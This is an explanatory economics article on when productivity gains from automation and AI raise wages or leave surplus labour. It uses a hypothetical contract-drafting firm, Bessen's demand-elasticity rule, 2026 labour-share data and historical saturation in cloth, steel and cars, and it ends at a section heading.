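# When Productivity Gains from Automation Raise Wages and When They Leave Surplus Labour

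## Productivity, wages and surplus labour: the basic concepts

Automation is the transfer of a task from a worker to a machine or a computer system. It is one of the main ways to raise productivity, the output per hour of work. Pay and productivity have risen together over most of the industrial era, but many workers lost their trades. Spinning and weaving machines took over the work of skilled artisans, and computer-controlled machine tools later took over much of the work of machine operators. Labour economists ask when productivity gains from automation raise workers' pay, and when they leave more people looking for a kind of work than employers want to hire. AI systems that draft text, write code and handle clerical work have made the question current again.

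The real wage is pay measured by what it buys, so it rises when pay goes up faster than prices. Labour demand is the amount of work that employers want to hire at each wage, and labour supply is the amount that people offer at each wage. An employer takes on another hour of work as long as that hour brings in at least what it costs. Productivity therefore affects pay, because an hour that yields more is worth more to the employer, provided the extra output still sells at a good enough price.

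### A firm that prepares contracts

A hypothetical firm prepares contracts for small businesses. It employs ten drafters, who each work 40 hours a week at $50 an hour. A contract takes eight hours, so the firm produces 50 a week. It charges $500 per contract, of which $400 covers the drafter's pay and $100 covers rent, equipment and profit. The firm then adopts an AI system, whose cost is small enough to leave out of the calculations below. A contract now takes four hours, so productivity has doubled.

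The halving can come about in two ways. The system may suggest clauses and catch errors while the drafter still does every part of the job, only faster, which economists call augmentation. Or the system may write the whole first draft, which used to take four hours, and leave the drafter the four hours of interviewing the client and checking the result. This is automation in the strict sense, because a task has passed from a person to a machine. The review *Automation* (Restrepo, 2023) gives the example of welding car parts, a narrow task in which a robot can fully replace a person. Automation lowers demand for the people who used to do the task (the displacement effect), but it also cuts costs, which raises output and with it demand for the work that people still do (the productivity effect). Output per hour at the contract firm is the same under automation and augmentation, but only automation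 takes a task away from the drafters, which matters to those who are good at first drafts but poor with clients.

### Three separate questions

People who ask whether automation is good for workers may have any of three things in mind.

One is whether the industry employs more people. The ten drafters can now prepare 100 contracts a week. If the lower price brings in only 70 orders, seven drafters are enough; if it brings in 120, the firm needs twelve. The answer depends on how strongly buyers respond to a lower price, which economists measure as the price elasticity of demand. Looking at a single firm can be misleading, because the first firm to adopt the system can undercut its rivals, take their clients and hire while they lay people off. Most studies of individual firms report that adopters gain sales and jobs relative to their competitors, and Restrepo points out that theory predicts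 this regardless of what happens to employment in the whole economy.

Workers' pay does not double when their output per hour doubles, because an employer has to offer only what it takes to hire them. That depends on how many people can do the job and what other work they could do. If a firm with ten drafters now needs twelve, and a new one can be trained in a month, employment rises but pay hardly changes. If the firm needs only seven, and the other three have no other trade, they compete for the remaining jobs, and pay falls even for the drafters who keep theirs.

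The average wage is the mean real wage across the whole economy. Suppose every firm in the industry adopts the system and competition passes the full saving on to clients, so that the price of a contract falls by 40%, from $500 to $300. If contracts account for 0.5% of all spending, everyone's pay then buys about 0.2% more. If drafters earn 0.5% of all wages and their pay falls by 10%, the average drops by 0.05%. The average wage therefore ends up about 0.15% higher, provided the drafters who leave find other work at their old rate. The same software has reduced jobs in the industry and pay in the occupation while raising the average wage.

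### The wage identity

For the average wage there is a piece of exact accounting. The labour share is the part of income that goes to workers. The average wage therefore equals output per worker multiplied by the labour share, and for small changes the growth rates add:

growth of the average wage ≈ growth of output per worker + growth of the labour share

Suppose output per worker is $100,000 and the labour share is 60%, so the average wage is $60,000. If output per worker rises by 10% to $110,000 and the labour share falls to 57%, the average wage rises by 4.5% to $62,700 (57% of $110,000). Adding the growth rates gives nearly the same result. The three-percentage-point fall in the labour share is 5% of its original level, and 10% minus 5% is 5%. The results differ slightly because adding growth rates is an approximation, which is more accurate for smaller changes. For the average wage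 to stay at $60,000, the labour share would have to fall to about 54.5%.

The identity is true by definition, so it cannot explain anything by itself. Automation can raise output per worker and lower the labour share at the same time, and the identity does not show which change will be larger. It also covers only the mean, so the $62,700 figure is compatible with a steep loss for contract drafters and a gain for everyone else.

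### The United States in 2026

In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour in US businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Hourly pay including benefits rose 4.5%, and the prices of what those businesses produce rose 4.1%, so hourly pay measured in output grew by about 0.4%. In the bureau's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) series, the labour share fell by 1.6% over the same year to 53.0%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Subtracting the 1.6% fall in the labour share from the 2.1% rise in productivity gives 0.5%, so the identity holds apart from rounding. These figures are preliminary, and the bureau will publish revisions on December 8.

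Workers spend their pay on consumer goods, however, so real hourly pay is usually measured against consumer prices rather than output prices. Consumer prices rose more slowly than output prices over the year, and real hourly pay on this measure rose 1.0%. Between 2017 and the third quarter of 2026, consumer prices rose faster than output prices. Output per hour rose 21.9% over that period while the labour share fell 6.3%, so hourly pay rose about 14% relative to output prices. Relative to consumer prices it rose only 10.8%, about half as much as output per hour.

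Other figures for the labour share differ mostly in what they count as labour income and output. In September the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) put the nonfarm business share at 52.8% for the second quarter. New national accounts data have since raised that figure to about 53.4%, judging by the bureau's *Nonfarm Business Sector* index. The series counts employees' pay and benefits plus an estimate for the self-employed, which assumes they earn as much per hour as employees. The denominator is the output of nonfarm businesses, roughly 76% of GDP, and excludes government, nonprofit institutions and owner-occupied housing.

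Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports a lower figure from the Commerce Department, 49.6% for the third quarter. That puts 2026 on course to be the first year since 1929 in which employees received less than half of the country's income. This measure divides employees' pay and benefits by gross domestic income, the total of all incomes from production, and makes no allowance for the labour of the self-employed. The total is also broader, since it includes taxes on production and imports and the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves. Figures nearer 42% count only wages and salaries; benefits and payroll contributions made up another 9% of gross domestic income in the first quarter, according to Daily Tidings' *Oregon Paychecks Fall Behind*. Many economic models assume a share of about 60%, which is close to the post-war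 norm. Because these measures differ, changes in the share are meaningful only within one series. The gap between 52.8% for one quarter and 49.6% for the next does not show that workers lost three points of income over a summer.

*The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income* (Long, 2026) disputes the inference that whatever workers lose must go to shareholders. Long calculates that wages and salaries grew by 68% between early 2015 and early 2026, while dividends and interest payments grew by 52%. Most of the growth in profits was in earnings that companies kept for reinvestment, which rose 168%. This is a fair correction to some of the headlines, though retained earnings still belong to shareholders. Homeowners' rent cannot explain the whole decline either, because the labour share series for nonfarm business excludes owner-occupied housing and has still reached a record low.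 When the labour share falls, the average wage lags behind output, whoever receives the difference.

The decline in labour's share of income began long before AI systems could do office work. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, charts the nonfarm business share from a high of 66.2% at the end of 1960. In Liberty Street Economics' *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York report that the share hovered around 63% through the late twentieth century and began a sustained fall in the early 2000s. They found that practically all of the fall in the payroll share between 2019 and 2024 happened within industries, as in the two previous downturns, rather than through output shifting towards industries that spend little on labour. They see little reason to treat the latest decline as a new phenomenon.

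Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, similarly argues that the recent productivity gains come from a decade of ordinary automation, cost-cutting and capital spending, and largely predate the AI boom (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*). Official figures are consistent with his view. Productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, faster than in the previous business cycle but equal to the average since 1947. Scheid (2026), however, attributes part of the rise in productivity to AI adoption. The New York Fed's breakdown by industry stops in 2024, too early to settle whether AI contributed to the further fall in workers' share of income in 2026. Older machines and software may still explain much of the decline, which began before AI. Restrepo treats automation as a potential cause of the fall since the 1980s, while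 other economists point to the rise of very large firms and to wider profit margins.

### Surplus labour and the amount of work

Excess labour supply means that more people seek a kind of work than employers will hire at the going wage. Unemployment is its most visible form, but the unemployment figures may include only some of the drafters whom the contract firm no longer needs. One may accept less money to stay in the trade, which pulls down the pay of other drafters. Another may take a job with too few hours, or one that makes no use of a drafter's skills. Someone close to retirement may stop looking for work, and official statistics would then not count that person as unemployed. A low unemployment rate is therefore weak evidence that automation has left no surplus labour. According to Restrepo, displaced workers can end up with lower real wages and less employment when they cannot move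 into tasks that machines do not yet do and the productivity gains are modest.

Some people go further and expect a country to run out of work as machines do more of it. Economists call this the lump-of-labour fallacy. The mistake is to treat work as a fixed stock, so that every hour a machine takes over is an hour lost to people for good. Suppose that orders at the contract firm stay at 50 a week and five drafters have to go. Between them they lose $10,000 a week in pay. The firm's clients now have that $10,000 if the price has come down, its owners have it if the price has not, and the remaining drafters have some of it if they have managed to bargain for a raise. When the recipients spend or invest the money, they create demand for somebody's work. (If they hoard it, total spending can fall short, and unemployment can follow.)

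The American figures since 2017 illustrate the size of the error. Output per hour rose 21.9%, so businesses could have produced the same amount as in 2017 with 18% fewer hours of work. Instead, they produced 29.1% more and used 5.9% more hours.

None of this guarantees the five drafters a job. A client who saves $200 on a contract may put it towards a new kitchen, which creates work for joiners and fitters but not for contract drafters. How soon the five find other jobs, and at what pay, depends on their other skills and on which industries are hiring.

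## How buyers' response to lower prices changes employment in an industry

When a contract takes half as long to prepare, ten drafters all keep their jobs only if clients order twice as many contracts. How many more they order depends on how far the price falls and on the price elasticity of demand (ε), which is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by 1%. The economist James Bessen derived a simple rule linking this elasticity to employment in an industry. Much of the dispute about AI and jobs in software, law and accounting depends on the value of ε in each industry.

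### The basic rule

Bessen (2018), in *AI and Jobs*, assumes that labour is the only cost and that competition keeps the price equal to that cost. Let w be the hourly wage and A be productivity, the output per hour. One unit of output takes 1/A hours, so its price is

p = w / A

At that price buyers want D(p) units. Since each unit takes 1/A hours, the hours of work in the industry are

L = D(w / A) / A

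Productivity appears twice in this formula. If A rises by 1%, the price falls by 1% and buyers want ε% more, but every unit also takes 1% less work. Together these give

change in employment ≈ (ε − 1)% for each 1% gain in productivity

The same result follows from buyers' total spending. Under these assumptions, everything buyers spend goes to workers, so at a given wage, employment can rise only if total spending rises. After a price cut, this happens only when ε is above 1.

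The contract firm starts with ten drafters, 50 contracts a week and a price of $400, which leaves out the $100 for rent, equipment and profit. The table assumes that all firms in the industry are alike and that ε stays constant as the price falls.

| ε | Change in jobs after a 10% productivity gain | Contracts a week after productivity doubles | Drafters after productivity doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
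| 0.5 | −5% | 71 | 7 |
| 1 | none | 100 | 10 |
| 2 | +10% | 200 | 20 |

Bessen points out that the elasticity of demand (ε) determines whether productivity growth raises or lowers employment in an industry, while the rate of that growth affects only how quickly employment changes. Many people fear that AI will eliminate jobs because it improves so quickly, but where ε is above 1, faster improvement speeds up hiring.

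The rule holds the wage, buyers' incomes and the quality of the product constant. Better quality or faster delivery can raise demand even if the price doesn't change. A client who used to wait a week for a contract, for example, may order more contracts once each takes a day. The elasticity can also change over time. Bessen estimates that it fell from above 2 to below 0.2 for American cotton cloth, steel and cars. The rule uses the elasticity for the whole industry, which is much lower than for a single firm that undercuts its rivals.

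### When labour is only part of the cost

Most industries also pay for equipment, buildings and materials. Suppose labour's share of costs is s, and a new tool lets each hour of labour accomplish 1% more. For the employer this is like a 1% cut in the price of labour. The cost of a unit falls by only s%, so buyers want sε% more. Labour has also become cheaper relative to equipment, so firms use more of it in equipment's place. The size of this shift depends on the elasticity of substitution σ, which measures how readily firms replace one input with another when relative prices change. The rule becomes

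change in employment ≈ (sε + (1 − s)σ − 1)% for each 1% gain

With a labour share of 0.6, a σ of 0.5 and an ε of 1.5, the expression equals 0.9 + 0.2 − 1 = 0.1, so a 10% productivity gain raises employment by about 1%. If ε is 0.5 instead, the expression equals 0.3 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.5, and the same gain cuts employment by about 5%. Output per hour rises by about 8% in both cases, rather than 10%, because firms use less equipment per unit of output. Employment stays the same when ε is about 1.33, so an industry can lose jobs even if its demand is elastic in the textbook sense (ε above 1).

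The sum sε + (1 − s)σ is much older than the debate about AI. Employers want workers only for what they produce, so economists call the demand for labour a derived demand. Alfred Marshall and later John Hicks worked out four rules for how strongly this demand responds to the cost of labour. The response is larger when buyers are sensitive to the price of the product (a high ε), when firms can easily swap labour for other inputs (a high σ), and when suppliers of those inputs can provide more without charging more. It is also larger when labour makes up more of the cost (a high s), although Hicks showed that this holds only if ε exceeds σ. The sum keeps the price of equipment fixed, so it assumes that suppliers can provide any amount at that price.

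Marshall's reasoning also helps us guess ε when the buyer is another business. A shop owner who needs a contract for a $50,000 lease is unlikely to sign a second lease just because the contract now costs $300 instead of $500, since the contract is such a small part of the total cost. Lawyers, accountants and programmers sell much of their work to businesses in this position, though a low price may also attract small firms that used to do without.

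### When a machine takes over the task

So far the tool has made workers faster, which is augmentation. Automation needs a different calculation. Suppose that tasks come in fixed proportions, so that every contract needs one first draft and one client interview. A machine takes over 1% of the workers' tasks and saves a fraction a of what those tasks used to cost. Each unit now takes 1% less labour. Its cost falls by s × a %, because labour is only a part of the cost and the machine saves only a part of that. Buyers respond by wanting ε × s × a % more. Jobs therefore grow only if

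ε × s × a > 1

If inputs are used in fixed proportions, the labour share is 0.6, and a machine does a task for 45% less than the workers it replaces, employment rises only if the price elasticity of demand, ε, exceeds 1 ÷ (0.6 × 0.45), or about 3.7. If a free tool makes workers faster instead, ε has to exceed only 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7.

To keep employment steady, buyers must respond more strongly to lower prices when a machine replaces labour than when a free tool makes workers faster. If a free tool makes a drafter faster, the firm saves the full wage for every hour it no longer needs. If a machine does the work, the firm saves the wage but has to pay for the machine, so each hour of lost work brings a smaller price cut. This difference mostly disappears when the automation is software that costs almost nothing to run, while an augmentation tool with a high licence fee has the same drawback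 as a machine.

At the contract firm, which charges $500 per contract, the AI system halves drafting time, replacing four hours of work that cost $200. Orders must therefore double to keep the ten drafters busy. If the system is nearly free and competition passes on the whole saving, the price falls to $300, and orders double if ε is about 1.4. If the system costs $110 per contract, the price falls only to $410, and ε must be about 3.5. Economists call machines that replace workers but save little "so-so automation". In this respect, they are worse for jobs in the industry than machines that save a lot.

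Firms may also use more of the machine's cheap output in place of the workers' remaining tasks, for example by sending clients an automated questionnaire instead of interviewing them. Buyers must then respond even more strongly to lower prices for employment to grow. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) gives two conditions for cheaper work to create more work: demand must respond strongly to price, and technology must be a poor substitute for people. Easier substitution (a higher σ) was good for jobs in the previous formula because augmentation makes labour the cheaper input, but it is bad for jobs here because automation makes the machine cheaper.

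If machines can do an entire job, no elasticity of demand is high enough to preserve employment in it, because machines would do all the work that extra orders bring. Bessen traced the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 American census to 2010 and found that only one, elevator operator, had disappeared largely because of automation. Others, such as boarding-house keeper, disappeared because people stopped wanting the service. Bessen inferred that AI would also automate most jobs only in part over the following 10 or 20 years. He based this partly on AI's poor performance at many human tasks in 2018, but AI systems have since learned to do a good number of them.

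### When the saving does not reach buyers

These formulas all assume that competition forces firms to pass on their savings. A contract firm without close rivals could keep charging $500. Orders would then not grow, even if its clients were very sensitive to price, and five drafters would lose their jobs.

Economists call the part of a cost saving that reaches buyers the pass-through. Suppose that ε is 2 and the AI system is nearly free. If the firm passes on the full $200, the price falls to $300, orders rise to about 139 a week, and the firm needs fourteen drafters, so it hires four. If it passes on $100, the price falls to $400, orders rise to about 78 a week, and the firm needs eight drafters, so it lays off two. The buyers and the software are the same in both cases, so the difference in employment comes from the pass-through.

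A monopolist may still cut its price when its costs fall, because it can profit from selling more. If the demand curve is a straight line, a monopolist with constant unit costs earns the most by passing on half of the saving. If the price elasticity of demand (ε) is above 1 and the same at every price, it earns the most by cutting its price by the same percentage as its costs fell. Regulated fees, long contracts and hourly billing can also affect how soon buyers pay less. Under hourly billing, the client's bill falls as the hours fall, unless the firm raises its rate.

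The Atlanta Fed (2026) describes a survey in which American executives expected AI, on average, to raise productivity by 2.25% over three years and lower headcount by 1.2%. Under Bessen's basic rule, this implies an ε of about 0.5. But the executives may just as well expect buyers to respond strongly to lower prices but plan to cut prices only a little. Either explanation is consistent with the same headcount forecast, so the survey can't show which is correct.

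### The Jevons paradox in office work

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had raised Britain's coal consumption. Each engine needed less coal for the same work, but steam power became cheap enough for so many new uses that total consumption grew. Coal here corresponds to labour in an industry where ε is above 1.

In *The Jevons Employment Effect From AI* (2026), Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment company Apollo, argues that AI lowers the cost of work done by lawyers, accountants and consultants, so the market for it expands and the number of firms and workers grows. He explains that "when things get cheaper, demand goes up". That is true of almost any product, but it isn't enough to raise employment. With an ε of 0.5, clients buy more contracts and the industry still loses jobs.

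The note also offers little evidence. Its chart of growing professional employment is an illustration that isn't based on data. Two other charts show falling unemployment among young workers and a record number of new businesses, and Slok suggests that graduates with AI tools are founding firms that compete with established ones. Angelo (2026), in *A 160-year-old paradox explains why AI will create more lawyers and accountants*, replies that young people starting companies is not the same as law and accounting firms hiring more of them. Angelo also asks whether clients want many more legal memos and financial models, or whether professionals were already meeting most of the demand.

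A later note by Slok (2026), *AI Will Create More Jobs, Not Fewer*, offers medical imaging as a precedent. The cost of PET, CT and MRI scans has fallen by 70%, the number of scans has grown, and radiologists' employment and pay have both risen. For demand to be elastic over such a large price cut, the lower price alone would have to more than triple the number of scans. An ageing population and wider insurance cover can also increase the number. If the saving came from cheaper or faster scanners, a radiologist may still need as long as before to read each scan, in which case any extra scan means extra work. AI that reads the scans would reduce that time, so radiologists' total work would grow only if the number of scans rose by more than enough to offset the time saved on each one.

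The record of earlier software in law and accounting is mixed. Bessen reports that paralegal employment rose while the market for electronic discovery software, which searches documents for use in lawsuits, was booming. In accounting, according to Angelo, software eliminated many bookkeeping jobs while the industry grew, and the gains went to a smaller number of highly skilled accountants.

The response to lower prices also varies within each profession. Many people who need a will or have a dispute with a landlord go without a lawyer because of the cost, so cheaper advice could bring in new clients. A company that has to file one tax return a year will still file only one if the price halves. It might buy more tax planning, but that is a separate service with its own elasticity. Slok's forecast for whole professions requires the demand that grows when prices fall to outweigh the demand that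 does not, and the notes do not establish that it does.

Rapid growth in the use of AI is weak evidence about demand for lawyers, whose services are a different product with different buyers, though it is sometimes taken as proof of the paradox. *Jevons Paradox in AI* (Dubach, 2026) reports that Google processes 330 times as many tokens (the small pieces of text that AI models read and write) as it did two years ago, but that prices have fallen almost as fast. If lower prices explain all of the growth, ε for AI computing is close to 1, which is useful to investors assessing revenue.

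### Software developers

Programming is the best available test, because AI tools spread early there and businesses always want more software. According to Fortune (2026), Svenja Gudell, chief economist of the job site Indeed, told a conference that demand for workers was growing most in the sectors most exposed to AI, with software as the main example.

Indeed's own figures support this for the past year but contradict it over a longer period. In July 2026 Indeed Hiring Lab reported that US vacancies for software developers had risen by almost 15% since the launch of the AI coding agent Claude Code in February 2025, while vacancies overall had fallen by 7%. But developer vacancies were 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level, while vacancies overall had returned to theirs. The occupations most exposed to AI lost the most vacancies between May 2022 and May 2026, although they generally recovered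 the most in the last year of that period.

Both the fall and the recovery have explanations that do not involve buyers responding to cheaper software. *What is really happening to jobs?*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, points to the sharp rise in American interest rates that began in March 2022, eight months before the release of ChatGPT. It also cites over-hiring during the pandemic, and remote work, which slows learning on the job and makes young recruits less attractive. If interest rates and over-hiring caused much of the slump, part of the recovery may have come as their effects faded.

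The investment boom may also explain some of the growth in developer vacancies. Senior roles account for 71% of the increase between May 2025 and May 2026, and jobs with AI in the title for 37% (the two groups overlap), so some of the new developers are presumably building AI products. Such hiring raises demand for labour, but not through Slok's mechanism, in which customers buy more of an existing service because it has become cheaper.

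The rebound may also have ended. Rachitsky (2026) finds in *State of the tech job market*, a November report, that demand for engineers has stalled. The report is based on job openings at more than 9,000 technology companies and on hiring records. Technology companies are still adding jobs quickly, but mostly outside software.

Vacancies can rise because of turnover as well as growth, so employment at firms that adopt AI is more direct evidence. Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, linked AI spending to workforce records at 21,559 American firms. After adoption, heavy spenders increased employment by about 10% and entry-level employment by 12%, while light spenders saw no statistically significant change. Heavy spenders averaged $33.67 per employee per month in their first three months and light spenders $2.78, according to PYMNTS's *AI Adoption Fuels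 Hiring, Not Layoffs, New Data Shows*.

Thirty-four dollars a month is a small sum to explain growth of 10%. Firms already planning to expand may be the most eager to buy AI. Even if AI caused their growth, they may have grown by taking business from slower rivals. Surveys that cover all kinds of firms show much smaller changes. SIEPR's review cites Census Bureau data in which only 5% of firms report any effect of AI on employment, with equal numbers reporting gains and losses.

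Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, examine an earlier step in the argument, whether AI makes software cheaper to produce. They followed 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026 and compared those that adopted AI coding tools early with those that adopted them later or not at all. AI agents, which carry out longer programming tasks with little supervision, raised lines of code by 30% and code submissions by 23%. But finished work did not increase by a statistically significant amount, and the data rule out a rise of more than 12%. Colleagues took longer to review the code and sent more of it back for revision. Employment did not change significantly either. The estimates rule out a decline of more than 2.9% in firms' total workforce, but they are too imprecise to rule out a decline as large as 13% among engineers.

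In terms of Bessen's rule, A had barely risen by the time these data ended. Without a large gain in finished software per hour of work, buyers have no large price cut to respond to, so stable employment is not evidence about the size of ε. Better agents, or AI that also reviews the code, could remove the bottleneck, and the Jevons argument can't be properly tested until that happens.

### Elasticities in OpenAI's jobs framework

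Richmond (2026), in OpenAI's *The AI jobs transition framework*, offers estimates for the whole American labour market. The paper sorts 921 occupations by how much of the work AI could do, whether the job still needs a person for physical, legal or personal reasons, and how strongly demand would respond to a lower price. Occupations where AI could do much of the work and demand would respond strongly could grow with AI. They account for 12% of jobs. Among the other occupations where AI could do much of the work, those that still need a person "will reorganize", possibly with fewer workers (24% of jobs), and the rest are at high risk of automation (18%). The remaining 46% of jobs are likely to see less change in the short term.

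The elasticities are estimates by a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Richmond gave the model a description of each occupation's tasks and asked how much more customers would buy over the next two to three years if the price of the occupation's output fell by 10% with no change in quality. An answer of 15% more corresponds to an ε of 1.5. The instructions were to favour higher values where a low price would attract new buyers or more frequent use, and lower values where emergencies, legal requirements, public budgets or insurance payments fix the quantity.

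The estimates are near the bottom of the scale for firefighters and near the top for graphic designers and software developers, with the chart reaching about 1.8. That value would be enough for job growth under augmentation with the labour share of 0.6 used above, but it is only about half of the 3.7 needed when a machine takes over tasks and saves 45%. Richmond acknowledges in general terms that automation could cut costs so far, and make output so abundant, that demand would not keep up.

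Richmond calls the elasticities "GPT-generated proxies" and says they are no substitute for causal evidence. Richmond checks them against published work. The model's values for teachers are between 0.3 and 0.45, while a study of teachers in Wisconsin found 0.72. Richmond considers these largely consistent, although the published figure is around twice as high. The comparison is also loose because the Wisconsin figure appears to measure demand for teachers, while Richmond's model estimated demand for what teachers provide. The two can differ considerably under the Hicks-Marshall formula. Richmond also names home health aides among the least elastic occupations, although their value of 0.8 is well above those for teachers.

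A language model is trained on what economists and journalists have written about demand for various services, so its answers probably reflect their opinions. If the framework agrees with common opinion, that is therefore only weak evidence for either. Early data have given the estimates little support so far. Between the first quarters of 2024 and 2026, unemployment rose by 0.3 percentage points in each of the three groups that Richmond expects AI to affect, including the one expected to grow, and by 0.6 points in the group expected to change less. Rachitsky reports that demand for designers at technology companies is at a record low, even though graphic designers are among the occupations with the highest estimated elasticity. However, the two groups of designers are not identical, and a short slump can have many causes.

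Richmond describes the categories as a map of where pressure may appear first, not as forecasts. That caution is appropriate, especially for the 12%, because whether an exposed occupation grows or shrinks depends on an elasticity that nobody has observed.

### Which elasticities economists have measured

Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago, considers this the central gap in the debate. In Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, the example is a firm whose ten workers each make one calculator a day. If each worker learns to make ten and customers want no more calculators than before, the firm dismisses nine people. If lower prices bring in more than ten times as many orders, it hires. Lists of occupations by AI exposure cannot distinguish these cases, because they describe what the technology can do and contain no information about customers. (Imas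 also stresses the number of separate tasks in a job, which affects whether a firm can do without the worker altogether.)

Imas argues that economists have not measured most of the elasticities needed for such predictions, and has called for a "Manhattan Project" to collect more real-time economic data, as The Argument reports. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) also says researchers do not know which jobs will see growing demand.

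ε is hard to measure for a service. Researchers need a price change whose cause is unrelated to demand. If software becomes cheaper during an investment boom, customers buy more because of both the lower price and the boom, so a simple comparison of prices and quantities overstates the elasticity. Services also lack natural units. A lawyer using AI may provide twice as much advice in an hour as before, so the price of advice can fall even if the hourly rate does not. Buyers' response also grows over time, as new customers learn that they can afford the service.

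Medical care is an exception because researchers have tested different prices experimentally. The RAND Health Insurance Experiment, which began in the 1970s, randomly assigned American families to insurance plans that left them to pay different shares of their medical bills. The standard estimate from the experiment puts the price elasticity of demand, ε, at about 0.2. At that value, Bessen's basic rule implies that a 10% productivity gain would eliminate about 8% of jobs. But the experiment changed what patients paid, not what treatment cost to provide, so it cannot show how hospitals and insurers would respond to cheaper care. No comparable experiment exists for contract drafting, bookkeeping or most programming.

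## Saturated demand: why automated industries first hire and later shed workers

Even a reliable estimate of ε may not hold for long, because ε usually falls as a product becomes cheaper. Bessen recounts in the World Economic Forum's *Automation and jobs* that the average American adult owned one set of clothes in the early nineteenth century. When machines made cloth cheaper, people bought much more clothing. By the middle of the twentieth century, most closets were full, some cloth was going into curtains and upholstery, and further price cuts raised sales only slightly, which economists call saturation. An industry can therefore hire for decades while it automates and then lose most of its workers, even if productivity grows at a constant rate.

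### A demand curve made of different uses

Bessen (2017), in *Automation and Jobs*, starts from an idea that Jules Dupuit, a French engineer, published in 1844. The same good is worth more in some uses than in others. If stone becomes cheaper, people who already build with it save money, and others start to use it in place of brick or to pave roads. In Bessen's model, people buy the good for every use that is worth more to them than the price p. If F(p) is the share of possible uses worth less than p, demand as a fraction of the most that people would ever buy is

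D(p) = 1 − F(p)

and the price elasticity of demand is

ε = p × f(p) / (1 − F(p))

where f(p) is the density of uses worth about p. The top of the fraction measures the uses that a small price cut newly makes worthwhile, and the bottom measures the uses for which people already buy. At a high price hardly anyone buys, so a few newcomers are a large percentage increase.

The numbers in the table below are invented for illustration. Each person buys one unit if its value to them exceeds the price, and the logarithms of these values are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Labour is the only cost and the wage is 1, so employment per person is the share buying multiplied by the price.

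| Log price | Price | Share buying | ε | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.39 | 2% | 2.4 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 16% | 1.5 | 0.43 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 50% | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0.37 | 84% | 0.3 | 0.31 |
| −2 | 0.14 | 98% | 0.06 | 0.13 |

Each step down the table cuts the price by 63%. The first and last cuts bring in the same number of new buyers, about 14% of the population, but the first multiplies the number of buyers by seven while the last increases it by only a sixth. Employment peaks where ε passes through 1, at a price of about 1.35. Only 38% of people are buying at that price, so the industry starts to lose jobs long before the market is full.

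Bessen's own equation has the same form:

D = γ × [1 − Φ((ln(p/w) − μ) / σ)]

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, γ is the amount each person would buy at saturation, μ sets the typical value of a use, and σ is the spread of values. The illustration sets γ and σ to 1 and μ to 0. It also simplifies the model by letting each person buy only one unit, whereas Bessen's distribution covers different uses as well as different people. His equation divides the price by the wage w, which gives the time someone has to work to buy a unit.

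Bessen proves that normal, lognormal, exponential and uniform distributions all give an ε above 1 at high prices and below 1 at low ones. The pattern does not hold for a Pareto distribution, which economists often use for top incomes, because ε then stays constant until everyone is buying. An industry may also skip the hiring phase if its price is already low when automation begins.

### Cotton cloth, steel and cars

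Bessen tested the model on three American industries with long records. He measured output in yards of cloth, tons of raw steel, and numbers of cars and trucks, added net imports, and divided by the population to get consumption per person.

| | Cotton cloth | Steel | Cars and trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth per year | 2.9% (1820–1995) | 2.4% (1860–1982) | 1.4% (1910–2007) |
| ε at the start | 2.13 (1810) | 3.49 (1860) | 6.77 (1910) |
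| ε at the end | 0.02 (1995) | 0.16 (1982) | 0.15 (2007) |
| Variation in consumption explained by the model | 99% | 98% | 98% |

*Toil and Technology* (Bessen, 2015) reports that power looms eliminated 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth during the nineteenth century, yet the number of factory weavers grew. Over the same century, productivity in cotton textiles rose nearly 30-fold and consumption 100-fold, so the work needed to supply the country with cloth at least tripled. The number of production workers in mills weaving cotton and synthetic cloth later fell, from more than 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011, while the number in steelworks fell from more than 500,000 to 100,000. Employment in the car industry peaked nearly a century after employment in textiles.

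Productivity in textiles and steel grew at similar rates when these industries were hiring and when they were shedding workers, so a change in the pace of automation can't explain the shift. Faster productivity growth in manufacturing than in other sectors doesn't explain it either. In the nineteenth century, productivity grew by about 3% a year in textiles and steel and by 2.3% to 2.6% in grain farming, but textiles and steel were the industries that gained workers.

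The spread of values, σ, affects when employment stops rising and starts to fall. Bessen estimates σ at 1.29 for cloth, 0.77 for steel and 0.49 for cars. With these estimates, hours of work per head of population peak when consumption reaches about 24% of its saturation level for cloth, 52% for steel and 70% for cars. A narrow spread means many buyers enter the market at around the same price, which is why car manufacturing added jobs faster than textiles did despite slower productivity growth. Population growth and shorter working weeks make the number of workers peak later than hours per head.

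The data strongly support a weakening response of demand, but the close fit is much weaker evidence for the exact distribution of values. Consumption and productivity both rose for most of the period, and almost any smooth curve that flattens out will fit such data well. A simple quadratic curve also explains between 90% and 98% of the variation in the logarithm of consumption.

Bessen calls the elasticities "very rough estimates". Cities, roads and new uses for steel all grew alongside productivity, so the estimated effect of price includes their effects too. To check whether swings in demand had distorted the results, Bessen used the calendar year to predict productivity. This accounts for booms and slumps, but not for influences that grew steadily for a century. He writes that he aimed for accurate predictions rather than unbiased coefficients.

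Saturation also doesn't account for all the lost jobs. Bessen ends his estimates in 1995 for cloth and 1982 for steel because Americans later bought so much imported clothing and machinery, made with foreign cloth and steel, that his measure of consumption no longer worked. By his calculation, productivity growth without enough extra demand explains 71% of the textile jobs lost between 1950 and 2011 and 80% of those lost in steel. For textile jobs lost after 1995 the figure is 35%, and most of the rest were lost when foreign competition destroyed much of the American clothing industry.

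### Farming and Engel's law

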